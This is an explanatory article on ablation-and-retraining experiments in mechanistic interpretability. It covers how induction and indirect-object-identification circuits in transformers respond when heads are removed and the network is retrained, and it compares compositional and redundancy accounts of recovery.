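# Ablation and retraining experiments: do neural circuits reform after a component is removed?

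## Circuits, ablation and the question of regrowth

Ablation and retraining experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a trained neural network produce which behaviour. A researcher disables one part of a network, retrains the damaged network briefly, and then checks whether the lost ability has come back and which parts now produce it.

Suppose a small transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, has learnt to complete a phrase correctly when it appears for the second time in a text. One component in its second layer does most of the copying. A researcher removes that component and the copying stops. After a few hundred more training steps, with the component still missing, the copying returns. Training may have built a new copying component out of parts that did something else before, strengthened a spare that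 had contributed little, or led the network to complete the phrase by some other method. Accuracy on repeated text looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires examining the network's internal components. A newly built component would fit the view that circuits consist of distinct, jointly necessary pieces, while a strengthened spare would fit the view that networks hold near-copies of what they compute.

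### The residual stream, attention heads and MLP blocks

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. Much of the work on circuits relies on the description of a transformer's interior that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. Each position in the text has a long vector of numbers, its residual stream. The stream starts as a vector that stands for the token at that position, and each layer reads from it and adds its own output back in. Just before the prediction, the stream at position $i$ is therefore a sum:

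$$x_i = e_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} h(x)_i + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m(x)_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the starting vector, and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and MLP blocks. A final matrix turns $x_i$ into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability for that token.

Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. At position $i$ a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The comparisons, scaled so that they sum to one, are the attention weights $A_{ij}$. The head then outputs

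$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Queries and keys thus determine where the information comes from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block is a set of simple nonlinear units, or neurons, that processes each position separately.

The heads within a layer run in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs together. Removing one head deletes one term from the sum and leaves the other heads in that layer unchanged. Later components may behave differently because their input includes the altered sum.

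A circuit is a set of model components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat a model as a graph whose nodes are components, and a circuit as the part of the graph responsible for some behaviour. To check a proposed circuit, they disable everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

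That procedure may not identify a unique circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search on one copying task in five open Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The 75 circuits they extracted differed in structure, even between repeated searches under the same conditions, yet the differing connections worked almost interchangeably. So if a search finds one set of heads before ablation and another after retraining, the difference alone is poor evidence that the network has changed its method.

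### The induction circuit

The copying in the opening example has a well-understood mechanism. Take the tokens *vex lamp moss dune vex*, where the right continuation is *lamp*.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2, it copies information about *vex* into the residual stream, which then encodes both *lamp* and the token before it. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at position 5 from the current token, *vex*, and its keys from the information about preceding tokens. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head attends there and copies *lamp* into the residual stream at position 5, which raises the logit of *lamp*. The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on random strings.

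Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two properties on a repeated random sequence: it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). A common score for prefix matching, as *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives it, comes from a sequence of $N$ tokens shown twice:

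$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{N+1,\,2} + A_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + A_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

This is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token just after its first occurrence. It tests only half of the definition, since a head can attend to the right token without copying it.

Removing the previous-token head leaves the induction head's weights intact, but its keys no longer contain the previous-token information it needs to find a match. If the induction head is removed instead, that information is still present but no component uses it to make a prediction. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that induction depends on previous-token heads in three models of the one-billion-parameter class. Ablating the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy on a synthetic induction task to zero in two models and to 0.3% in the third, OLMoE. However, the starting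 accuracies were only 1% to 5%, and ablating randomly chosen heads in OLMoE already cut accuracy from 4.8% to 1.3%, so the other two models provide clearer evidence.

A model can also produce the same output in a second way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, of what they call pointer arithmetic. An early head attends from the second *vex* back to the first and copies over its position, "1". A later head adds one to that number and attends to position 2. This method works only in models that write position information into the residual stream. Such a model could in principle recover the copying after losing its previous-token head, without rebuilding that head.

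Both routes need one attention layer to feed another. Olsson and colleagues found that ordinary one-layer models never showed the sharp early improvement in using context that accompanies induction heads in deeper models. One-layer models did show it after a change to the architecture that blended each position's key with the previous position's key, which does the job of a previous-token head. A two-layer network might therefore replace one lost head in either layer, but if it loses a whole attention layer, no amount of retraining can bring back the standard circuit.

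### The IOI circuit

The other circuit researchers return to most often is larger and comes from a model trained on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts.

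Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It finds the name that occurs twice and outputs the other one. At the second *John*, duplicate-token heads attend to the first *John* and write a signal that the name has appeared before, and where. Previous-token and induction heads deliver the same signal by the matching trick described above, used here to point to a position instead of copying a token. At the final word, *to*, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up the signal and write it into the queries of three name-mover heads. A name-mover head attends to names and copies whatever it attends to. The signal steers its attention away from *John* and so toward *Mary*, which raises the logit of *Mary*. Two negative name-mover heads lower that logit, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

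The seventh class matters most to the question of regrowth. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying within the same run. They called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name-mover heads".

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested what a head does without relying on its attention pattern. The test passed the internal vector for a name through the head's value and output matrices, converted the result into logits, and counted how often the same name was in the top five. It was there more than 95% of the time for the name-mover heads, against less than 20% for an average head. The same test can help show whether a head that has become important after retraining does the old head's job.

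### What ablation replaces, and what it can show

Ablating a component means overwriting its output with something that carries no information about the current input. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy. A likely reason, they suggested, is that later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, which zeroing removes along with the information.

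Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set determines what is lost. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, so a name-mover head's replacement value still indicated that a name was due at this point, but not which one.

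In resampling ablation, the researcher runs the network on a different input and inserts the component's output from that run. The inserted output is realistic but carries information about the wrong input. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the choice among zero, mean and resampled values can change which circuit a search recovers for the same model and task. Terminology also varies. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* applies the terms "zero" and "mean" to a head's attention scores rather than its output.

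The choice of ablation method also affects retraining. After zero ablation, part of the damage may come only from the missing offset, which training can repair by adjusting a few constants elsewhere, without any component learning to copy. Some quick early recovery after zero ablation is therefore expected under any theory of circuits.

An ablation without further training shows whether the behaviour currently depends on the component in that network, with everything else in place. The result is easy to misread. Wang and colleagues give the example of two identical circuits running in parallel, where removing one has no effect because the other is enough, even though both are in use. The result also changes over time. Dong (2026), in the single-author preprint *The Kinetics of Training*, ablated heads one at a time in Pythia models of several sizes and measured copying. In the smallest model,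 just after the ability appeared, exactly two heads were individually necessary, a previous-token head and an induction head. At the end of training, no single head was necessary in the models with 410 million and one billion parameters, and accuracy stayed at 0.95 whichever head Dong removed.

Retraining tests whether the network can do without the component once its weights are free to adjust. This adds information only if the ablation impaired performance, since otherwise there is nothing to recover. A negative result applies only to the amount of training and the data used. For example, if copying has not returned after a thousand steps, it might still have returned in a longer run.

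### Three things that go by the name of recovery

The first is self-repair, in which other components make up for the loss in the same forward pass (a single run of the network from input to output). No weights change, so whatever did the repairing must have been in the network before the damage. The backup name-mover heads are the standard example.

Recovery under permanent ablation is different because the weights change while the removed component stays disabled. The ability can only return through other parts of the network, so this case bears most directly on the opening question, and it leaves all three explanations open. To establish that a head is a functional replacement, a researcher has to show that it now performs the lost role and that ablating it removes the recovered ability.

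Regrowth in the strict sense means that the removed component itself comes back. It can happen after initial zeroing, where the researcher sets a component's weights to zero once and then lets training change them. If only a head's output matrix $W_O$ is zero, its queries, keys and values are still intact, and training has to relearn just the last step. If $W_V$ and $W_O$ are both exactly zero and the head has no bias terms, the gradient for every one of its matrices is zero, and the head stays dead. Regrowth could therefore look easy or impossible in the same network, depending on which matrices the researcher zeroed.

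A score can fall and recover even when no component has been removed, so this pattern alone doesn't show that a circuit has regrown. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes models that gain extra layers partway through training. Early growth steps disrupted prefix matching, which recovered quickly with more training. Much of that speed came from components that were already there, and most of the strongest induction heads at the end descended from copies of early ones.

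Circuits also change during ordinary training, without any ablation. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares the heads in the induction circuit when it first appeared with those in it at the end of training, in three models with about one billion parameters. Only about a third of the heads in the two sets combined were in both. In two of the models, some heads left the circuit and others joined, while in OLMo heads only joined. A head that starts copying text during retraining might therefore have done so without the ablation. Measuring how much would have changed anyway requires an undamaged copy of the network, trained for the same number of steps on the same data.

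## How an ablate-and-retrain experiment is run

A complete experiment has eight steps. The example is again the two-layer transformer that completes repeated phrases, and the component to remove is its induction head.

1. Locate the component. The researcher ablates heads one at a time in the intact network and records how far copying falls each time. The head to remove is one whose loss matters and whose attention pattern fits the role.
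2. Ablate the component, either permanently or by zeroing its weights once.
3. Measure the immediate loss, before any weight changes. Self-repair has already acted at this point, so the loss covers only what the other components fail to make up. If it is close to zero, the experiment stops here.
4. Fix the retraining conditions: the data, the number of steps, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and which weights may change. Dong froze each protocol and its pass criteria before the formal runs, a precaution against training on until the ability happens to return.
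5. Retrain, saving copies of the network along the way.
6. Measure the behaviour again, on text that the retraining data did not contain.
7. Search for a functional replacement: a head that matters more than it did before and now does the induction head's job.
8. Ablate the candidate, with the original ablation still in force. If copying disappears again, the recovered ability depends on that head.

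Several choices along the way can change the answer, starting with the way the researcher disables the component.

### Permanent ablation or initial zeroing

Permanent ablation needs a switch on the component's output. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple one, a gate that multiplies each component's output before it enters the residual stream. For a layer with $n$ heads, the attention output becomes

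$$a = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \xi_k h_k$$

where $h_k$ is the output of head $k$, and $\xi_k$ is 1 for a working head and 0 for an ablated one. The gate leaves the learned weights untouched. If it stays at zero during retraining, no gradient reaches the head's own matrices, because every path from them to the loss runs through the gate, so the head can't learn its way back. Many training recipes also shrink all weights slightly at every step, and the researcher has to exempt the ablated head from this to preserve it exactly. With the head preserved, the researcher can reopen the gate afterwards and see how the old head behaves in a network that has adapted to its absence.

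After initial zeroing, a fast recovery may show only that the erased matrix is easy to relearn when the rest of the head is intact. It would provide little evidence about whether other heads could have taken over, which is what permanent ablation tests.

### The replacement value

When an ablation lasts through thousands of training steps, the choice among zero, mean and resampled values also affects what the network learns. Zero and a fixed average are constants, which the rest of the network can learn to work around. A fixed average also goes out of date, because the weights that feed the component keep changing. Resampled values carry information about the wrong input at every step, so training pushes the later layers to ignore the component. Part of the measured recovery could then come from the network learning to filter out noise that the experiment introduced.

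The choice of replacement value affects some tests more than others. In the single-author preprint *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and found, for each prediction, the neurons and single attention channels that contributed most to the predicted token. Replacing these components changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with mean values and 75% with resampled values. When Oskin instead kept only these components and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

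According to Oskin, zero ablation does better in the reversed test because some contributions lower the predicted token's logit. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes these contributions too, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

An ablate-and-retrain experiment begins by removing a component, and the three replacement values gave nearly the same results for removal. But Oskin removed components that contributed heavily to the answer, and those contributions are lost whichever value is used. The results may differ more for a component that mainly contributes a constant offset. The replacement value could also determine the conclusion of the reversed test, which becomes relevant later if a researcher wants to show that a rebuilt circuit can do the job alone.

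Mean ablation stays closer to the network's normal activity than zero ablation, but it isn't always the better choice. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used zero ablation to measure how benchmark scores change when a group of heads is completely off, partly because mean ablation often failed to separate one group of heads from another. It presents zeroing as a deliberately aggressive removal test and doesn't claim it is the only correct method.

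The value is one of six choices that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify in any ablation of a transformer circuit:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLP blocks; a head's query, key and value inputs separately; neurons or finer features |
| What the ablation cuts | A node (a component's output to everything after it), an edge (its output to one later component) or a branch (one whole path from input to output) |
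| Replacement value | Zero, mean, a value from another input, or random noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those where the circuit acts |
| Direction | Destroying the signal on a normal input, or restoring it on a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices about how to ablate, such as which value to substitute, which positions to ablate, and whether to ablate nodes or edges. The original test of the IOI circuit disabled everything outside the circuit and kept 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues varied these three choices, some versions of the test scored above 100% and others below zero.

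A toy model in the same paper shows why no single setting is correct. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x", and one of its connections carries only information about position. Zeroing that connection removes the information and breaks the model. Resampling it has no effect, because a given position carries the same information in every input. Retraining would therefore have to restore the position information after zeroing, but would have nothing to restore after resampling.

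Whether the experiment removes a node or an edge also matters more once weights can change. Cutting an edge leaves the component running, so retraining can route the same information along another edge. The score would then recover without another component taking over the lost role.

### Data, length, learning rate and free weights

Retraining data has to contain enough examples of the lost ability. Dong mixed passages of repeated tokens into ordinary text and varied their share. The target ability appeared in all 10 runs above a certain share and in none of the 12 runs below it. Those networks were learning an ability for the first time, so the threshold may be different for networks relearning one after ablation. But a network that fails to recover copying when retrained on ordinary text might have seen too little repetition.

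Training only on the lost task can overwrite surviving parts of the network that the training data doesn't use. In small-scale experiments, Dong therefore trained on a mix of 70% lost-task examples and 30% questions that kept the surviving parts of the circuit in use. A narrow dataset also makes it easier for the network to learn a shortcut that gives right answers on that data without the original computation.

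The interpretation of a recovery depends on how long the network was retrained. If an ability returns within a few hundred steps, it probably depends largely on structure that survived the ablation. If retraining took as many steps as the original training, the network could have learnt the ability from scratch, so the final score is weak evidence of what survived. Step 5 includes saving copies of the network because the shape of the recovery curve is often more informative than its end point.

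The learning rate raises a similar problem. Training runs usually finish at a small fraction of their peak rate. If retraining continues at that low rate, the weights may move too slowly to build anything new, and the experiment will favour spare components that need only a little strengthening. Returning to the peak rate lets the weights change more, but it also disrupts circuits that the ablation didn't touch, so some of the later recovery only reverses damage caused by the retraining.

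Freezing some weights during retraining helps narrow down how the model recovered. Suppose the researcher removes the induction head and freezes the whole first layer, including the previous-token head. If copying returns, something in the second layer has learnt to use the signal the first layer already provided. If copying returns only when the first layer can also train, recovery probably required changes in both layers. If every weight were trainable, the same final score would fit either explanation.

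### The recovery fraction

The usual summary of the result is the share of the lost performance that retraining restores:

$$R = \frac{\text{retrained} - \text{ablated}}{\text{intact} - \text{ablated}}$$

$R$ is 0 if retraining restores nothing and 1 if it brings the network back to its original score. Take an invented example. The intact network completes 0.90 of repeated phrases correctly, ablation cuts this to 0.30, and retraining raises it to 0.84:

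$$R = \frac{0.84 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = \frac{0.54}{0.60} = 0.90$$

The retrained network has had extra practice, however, and the intact one hasn't. Suppose that an undamaged copy, given the same extra training, reaches 0.93. That is the level the damaged network would have reached without the damage, so it belongs in the denominator:

$$R = \frac{0.84 - 0.30}{0.93 - 0.30} = \frac{0.54}{0.63} \approx 0.86$$

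The correction is small here, but it can change the conclusion when the ablation did little harm. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) reports one model whose score fell from 0.434 to 0.385 after ablation and rose to 0.507 after retraining, which would give an $R$ of about 2.5.

A small denominator also makes $R$ unstable, so it is safer to average the scores over all prompts before taking the ratio. Miller and colleagues compared this order with averaging per-prompt percentages, using a closely related metric on the IOI task. Averaging the per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher figures, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

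Accuracy can stay flat while the network's preference for the right answer weakens, so researchers often measure logits instead. A single logit is misleading after an ablation, as Oskin explains. Removing components shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and inflates every logit together. The gap between the right token's logit and that of its strongest rival avoids this problem, because a shift common to all tokens cancels out.

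$R$ also doesn't count self-repair, because the ablated score already includes it. In Oskin's model, removing the top components lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42% to 50% of their summed contributions, and self-repair made up the rest. Two networks with the same $R$ may therefore have lost very different amounts of the original mechanism.

### Steps to a threshold

The researcher separately measures how fast the ability returns by setting a threshold, such as 0.75 accuracy, and counting the training steps until the network first crosses it. In the invented example, the damaged network might take 400 steps, while a new network trained from random weights might take 5,000.

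A network that lost a single head would need much less training than a new one even if it had to rebuild that head completely, because the new network has to learn everything, including how to represent tokens. A large saving therefore doesn't show that most of the circuit survived. A better comparison starts from a network that has learnt everything except the ability in question. Dong made one for a set of small-scale experiments by training it for 8,000 steps on questions that always had the same answer. The network learnt to produce answers but acquired none of the parts of the circuit under study.

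The threshold is arbitrary, so Dong recorded crossings at three levels to check that the results didn't depend on the choice. Runs that never cross it are a bigger problem, because leaving them out makes recovery look faster than it is. Dong counted them as infinitely slow when taking the median, then reran the unfinished cases with twice the training budget. These medians matched those from the longer runs in all three cases, whereas medians over successful runs alone were 15% to 19% too low.

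### Finding what took over

To find the replacement, researchers should compare each head's importance in the intact network, just after the ablation, and after retraining. A head that gains importance immediately after the ablation is a backup head, and no learning was involved. A head that gains importance only during retraining has changed its role, or its input has changed. Measuring only before the ablation and after retraining would not distinguish these cases.

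*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how much it helps to compare the intact model with the damaged one, in a test without retraining. The task was to pick out the eight known backup name-mover heads of the IOI circuit from the other heads in GPT-2 small. Each method was scored by the probability that it ranked a true backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing scores 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model scored 0.603. The best method that examined only the damaged model scored 0.767, and the paper's own method, which compares the two models, scored 0.941. A researcher who looks for backups only in the intact network will miss most of them, and may then mistake them for new circuitry formed during retraining.

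A head can be important to the retrained network without doing the same job as the removed head. For induction, the standard measure of a head's job is the prefix-matching score, often called the induction score. If one second-layer head's score in the invented example rises from 0.04 to 0.70 during retraining while the others stay the same, that head has taken on the matching. A separate test has to show that it also copies the token it attends to. If accuracy recovers while every induction score stays low, the network is probably completing the phrases by another method.

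The candidate then has to pass step 8, but a failure there isn't always conclusive, because several heads may share the role. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* describes a trained transformer in which ablating four first-layer heads together cut accuracy on a test task from 0.843 to 0.151. Ablating any one of the four alone left accuracy between 0.596 and 0.831. So if ablating a single candidate has little effect, the next move is to ablate the best few together before concluding that the search found the wrong heads.

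### Controls

Removing any part of a network does some damage, and retraining will repair some of it. The researcher therefore repeats the whole experiment with randomly chosen components of equal size. In the *Spectral Probe-Circuits* test, ablating four other heads from the same layer left accuracy on the task at 0.847. It also raised the model's loss on ordinary text from 1.706 to 1.802, nearly as much as ablating the four candidate heads, which raised it to 1.823. Since the general damage was roughly equal, the drop in task accuracy after ablating the candidates must have come from what those particular heads do.

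The randomly chosen control components shouldn't include members of the circuit. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* excluded its 20 top-ranked components, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* excluded the 300 heads with the highest induction scores. Even with these exclusions, random ablation can affect the behavior being measured. In *Temporal Dependencies*, removing 100 random heads raised the probability of the token that followed the repeated token's earlier occurrence in seven of eight models, perhaps because some of those heads had been suppressing copying. If ablating induction heads leaves this probability unchanged, that could therefore still be a sizeable loss compared with the random control.

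To rule out the extra training as the cause of a gain, the researcher should also train an undamaged network for equally long, on the same data in the same order and with the same learning rate. The researcher can use this second network to correct $R$, and can compare the two networks' induction scores to check whether the supposed replacement would have changed its role even without the ablation.

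Training a control network from scratch, with the component disabled throughout, tests whether the retraining budget is enough to teach the ability to any network. If the control also reaches 0.84 in the same number of steps, the ablated network's recovery is not evidence that its surviving structure helped. Training the control for longer shows whether the reduced architecture can learn the ability at all.

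The last control is to retrain only the readout, the final layer that turns internal activity into an answer. An ablation can leave the necessary information in the network but in a form that the old readout decodes incorrectly. If retraining the readout restores performance, the recovery comes from fixing that mismatch rather than from regrowing a circuit.

Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026), in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, ran this control on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. Each network had a core of 64 units and a separate module, modelled on the cerebellum, that added a learned signal to the core at every step. The networks learnt two tasks on strings of ones and zeros. The matching task was to determine whether the last bit matched the one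 a fixed number of steps earlier. The parity task was to determine whether the recent bits contained an odd or even number of ones.

Silencing the module's signal cut accuracy by an average of 0.37 on matching and 0.45 on parity, where chance accuracy is 0.5. Voce and colleagues then retrained only the readout. On matching, performance partly recovered at longer delays but stayed well below the intact network's. On parity, it hardly improved. A poorly fitted readout therefore can't account for most of the loss, and the core's activity no longer carried the answer in a form that a new readout could use. The result comes from three training runs per condition on very small networks. Because the core's weights stayed fixed, the experiment doesn't show whether the core could have learnt to solve the tasks without the module.

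A transformer's readout is its final matrix, which works on one position at a time and can't fetch a token from earlier in the text. If retraining this matrix alone brought back copying, information about the right token must already have been reaching the last position before the retraining.

### Heads that change roles without any damage

The undamaged control matters most when interpreting a new head. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models through ordinary training across 300 billion tokens. They counted a head as part of the IOI circuit only if it scored above 10% on a test of its role and ablating it reduced the logit difference, criteria similar to those in steps 7 and 8.

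In the model with 160 million parameters, one head in the fifth layer became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost its role toward the end of training as a head in the last layer took on more of that role. These changes happened without any ablation, and performance on the tasks stayed roughly level.

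The algorithm changed much less than the heads that implemented it. Tigges and colleagues measured how strongly each stage of the IOI circuit depended on the stage before it, at many points in training and in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Once the circuit had formed, these figures were stable and generally above 50%. The heads that act directly on the output accounted for more than 70% of the effect at their stage. No change of heads coincided with a dramatic change in the algorithm. The evidence comes from one family of models and a simple task, and harder tasks may allow more solutions.

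Tigges and colleagues found that circuit membership fluctuated more in the smaller Pythia models, so the risk of mistaking this turnover for repair is probably greatest in small models, which also take the least compute to retrain. The new head counts as a response to the ablation only if its role grows more in the damaged network than in the undamaged copy, preferably over several runs with different random seeds.

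## What the compositional and redundancy accounts predict

At least four explanations are consistent with an ablated network regaining its lost ability. They differ in their predictions about how much ablation reduces performance, how long retraining takes, and which components perform the task afterwards.

### A circuit as a set of necessary parts

On the compositional account, a circuit works only if all its parts work. In Dong's version, which is the most exact, a circuit is a set of $K$ jointly necessary parts, each a function that an attention head performs. $K$ is the number of heads that, if removed alone, would destroy a newly formed ability. For copying in the smallest Pythia model, $K$ is 2.

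In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call such an arrangement an AND gate, in which a component affects the output only if all the components that feed it are present. The induction circuit fits this description because, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the induction head can't produce the behaviour alone.

Olsson and colleagues include a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research that gives some idea of how precisely researchers can describe a head's function. The two-layer models in the replication often had one previous-token head and one induction head. When Scherlis replaced the previous-token head's attention with an exact look at the preceding token, the model kept 99% of the head's contribution. A simplified version of the induction head kept only about 65%, partly because the real head also matched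 longer phrases. After retraining, a replacement could therefore restore simple copying without doing everything the old head did.

On the compositional account, repair means building the missing part and connecting it to the remaining parts. In Scherlis's models, the previous-token head copied its information into a separate set of directions in the residual stream, and the induction head read from those directions. A new previous-token head would have to write to the same directions, or the induction head would have to learn to read from the new head's directions.

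"Compositional" also has a related meaning in this field, the reuse of whole circuits across tasks. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, located circuits for ten string operations, such as copying and reversing, in one transformer and combined them into subnetworks that could do further tasks. Such reuse is compatible with either account of repair, since a reusable circuit may or may not have spare copies.

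### The waiting-time law

Dong turns the compositional account into a prediction about time. Suppose a circuit is missing $m$ parts, and retraining is divided into short stretches called attempts. During each attempt, random differences between training batches may get missing part $i$ working, with a small probability $p_i$.

The derivation needs two assumptions. First, partial assembly earns no reward, so training doesn't hold on to some of the parts while it waits for the rest, and all $m$ have to fall into place in the same attempt. Second, the parts do so independently of one another. The probability of success in one attempt is then the product

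$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_m$$

If the parts are equally hard to form, each $p_i$ can be written as $e^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures the difficulty of a single part. The product becomes $P = e^{-\beta m}$. An event with probability $P$ per attempt takes $1/P$ attempts on average, so

$$\text{expected attempts} = \frac{1}{P} = e^{\beta m}$$

Each missing part multiplies the number of attempts by $e^{\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, one missing part takes about 1.65 attempts and two take about 2.72. With $\beta = 2.4$, one takes about 11 and two take about 122.

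Both values are close to Dong's estimates, which are 0.47 to 0.62 for circuits that regenerate in real language models and at least 2.40 for small transformers that learn parity. Dong interprets $e^\beta$ as the number of candidates that training effectively searches through for each part. That number is at least 11 for parity but below two for the regenerating circuits, so training real models would involve very little blind search. Taken literally, a $\beta$ of 0.5 also means a 61% chance of success per attempt, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that success is rare.

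Parity satisfies the no-reward assumption exactly. When determining whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, a network that reads only two bits is right half the time, no better than one that reads none. Real circuits satisfy the assumption less strictly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) presume that neither head in the induction circuit helps on its own. Dong accepts that parts with some independent use form early, and applies the law to the last step, where no such reward is left.

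The assumption matters more when $\beta$ is larger. Suppose instead that training keeps each part once it has formed and searches for two missing parts in parallel. With $\beta = 2.4$, the expected number of attempts falls from 122 to about 16. With $\beta = 0.5$, it falls only from 2.7 to 2.1, a difference that ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. If language models have a $\beta$ near 0.5, retraining times alone will hardly show whether the parts have to align together.

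When only one part is missing, recovery may not depend on a lucky attempt. A half-formed head in an otherwise complete circuit could already raise accuracy slightly, and training could then improve it step by step. The law is therefore more reliable for comparing one missing part with two than for predicting how long one takes to recover.

Independence can fail in two ways. Missing heads that all rely on the same change elsewhere in the network tend to appear together, so the wait grows more slowly than the law predicts. Heads that compete for a limited resource, such as capacity in a small network, make the wait grow faster than predicted. Dong treats any departure from the law as a measure of dependence between heads. The theory can then explain a departure in either direction, so a fair test has to fix $\beta$ and the expected direction in advance.

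Because success is rare, recovery time should also vary widely between runs. About one run in seven should take more than twice the average time, and about one in ten should take less than a tenth of it, so a single fast recovery is weak evidence that few parts were missing.

The law also predicts that a damaged network missing $m$ of a circuit's $K$ parts will recover the circuit $e^{\beta(K-m)}$ times as fast as a network missing all $K$ would learn it, if everything else is equal. For an induction circuit that has lost one of its two heads, the factor is 1.65 or 11 with the values above. But Dong's full equation for the rate also includes the number of heads still free to take on a new role and the share of relevant examples in the data. Heads take on other roles during training, so a trained network could have fewer missing parts than a new one and still recover no faster.

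### The copies model

According to the redundancy account, the network already contains several components that can do the same job. Chen and colleagues represent this as an OR gate, where a later component needs input from only one of the components that feed it. In the language models they examined, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often linked paths for different functions that the task required.

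Singh and colleagues found redundancy in very small, two-layer transformers that they trained to label an image by finding the matching image earlier in the sequence and copying its label. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads. Accuracy stayed around 98% whether the researchers ablated the strongest of these heads or ablated all the others and kept only that one. Redundant heads needn't be exact copies of each other. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes two heads in a 14-million-parameter model that help determine which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. Ablating one did the most harm early in training and ablating the other did the most harm later, whereas ablating both reduced performance more consistently throughout.

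A simple model shows what copies imply for retraining. Suppose that $r$ interchangeable heads each add $a$ to the logit of the right token, while the rest of the network favours a wrong token by $b$. After the researcher removes $k$ of the heads, the right token leads by

$$(r-k)a - b$$

With $r = 3$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.8$, the lead falls from 2.2 to 1.2 after one removal, to 0.2 after two and to $-0.8$ after three. Accuracy stays perfect through the first two removals and collapses at the third, even though each removal reduces the lead by the same amount. After two removals, retraining can restore the original lead by making the last head three times as strong. That head already helps, so the gradient points towards strengthening it from the first step. After three removals, no copy is left to strengthen, so retraining must form a new one.

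Retraining time should therefore stay short while any copy of the part survives, then jump to the time it takes to build the part. For Pythia's copying ability, Dong's measurements suggest that the jump would come after removing one or two heads in small or early models and three in large or late ones. These were the sizes of the smallest group of heads whose joint removal destroyed the ability.

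Ablation without retraining can already distinguish the two arrangements in simple cases. If two parts are both necessary, removing either one eliminates the behavior, and removing both does no more damage. If the parts are copies, removing either one does little damage, but removing both eliminates the behavior. Joint removal that does more damage than the sum of the separate removals therefore suggests that the parts are copies. For the IOI circuit, *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the name-mover heads together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

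Methods for finding circuits can bias this comparison. Most of them corrupt components in a working network and keep those whose loss affects the output. Chen and colleagues show that this recovers all the members of an AND gate but may miss members of an OR gate, because losing one changes nothing while another remains. Restoring components in a corrupted network has the opposite weakness and may miss members of an AND gate. Because the first procedure is more common, published circuits may look more compositional than the networks they come from.

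### Recovery that owes nothing to the old circuit

Retraining may teach the ability again, with no help from the surviving parts. Singh and colleagues trained their network from scratch with only one second-layer head active, and repeated this for each of the eight heads. Every version reached the same near-perfect performance as the full network, though slightly later. So if a researcher removed seven of the eight heads from a trained network and retrained it for long enough, the ability would probably return whether or not anything useful had survived.

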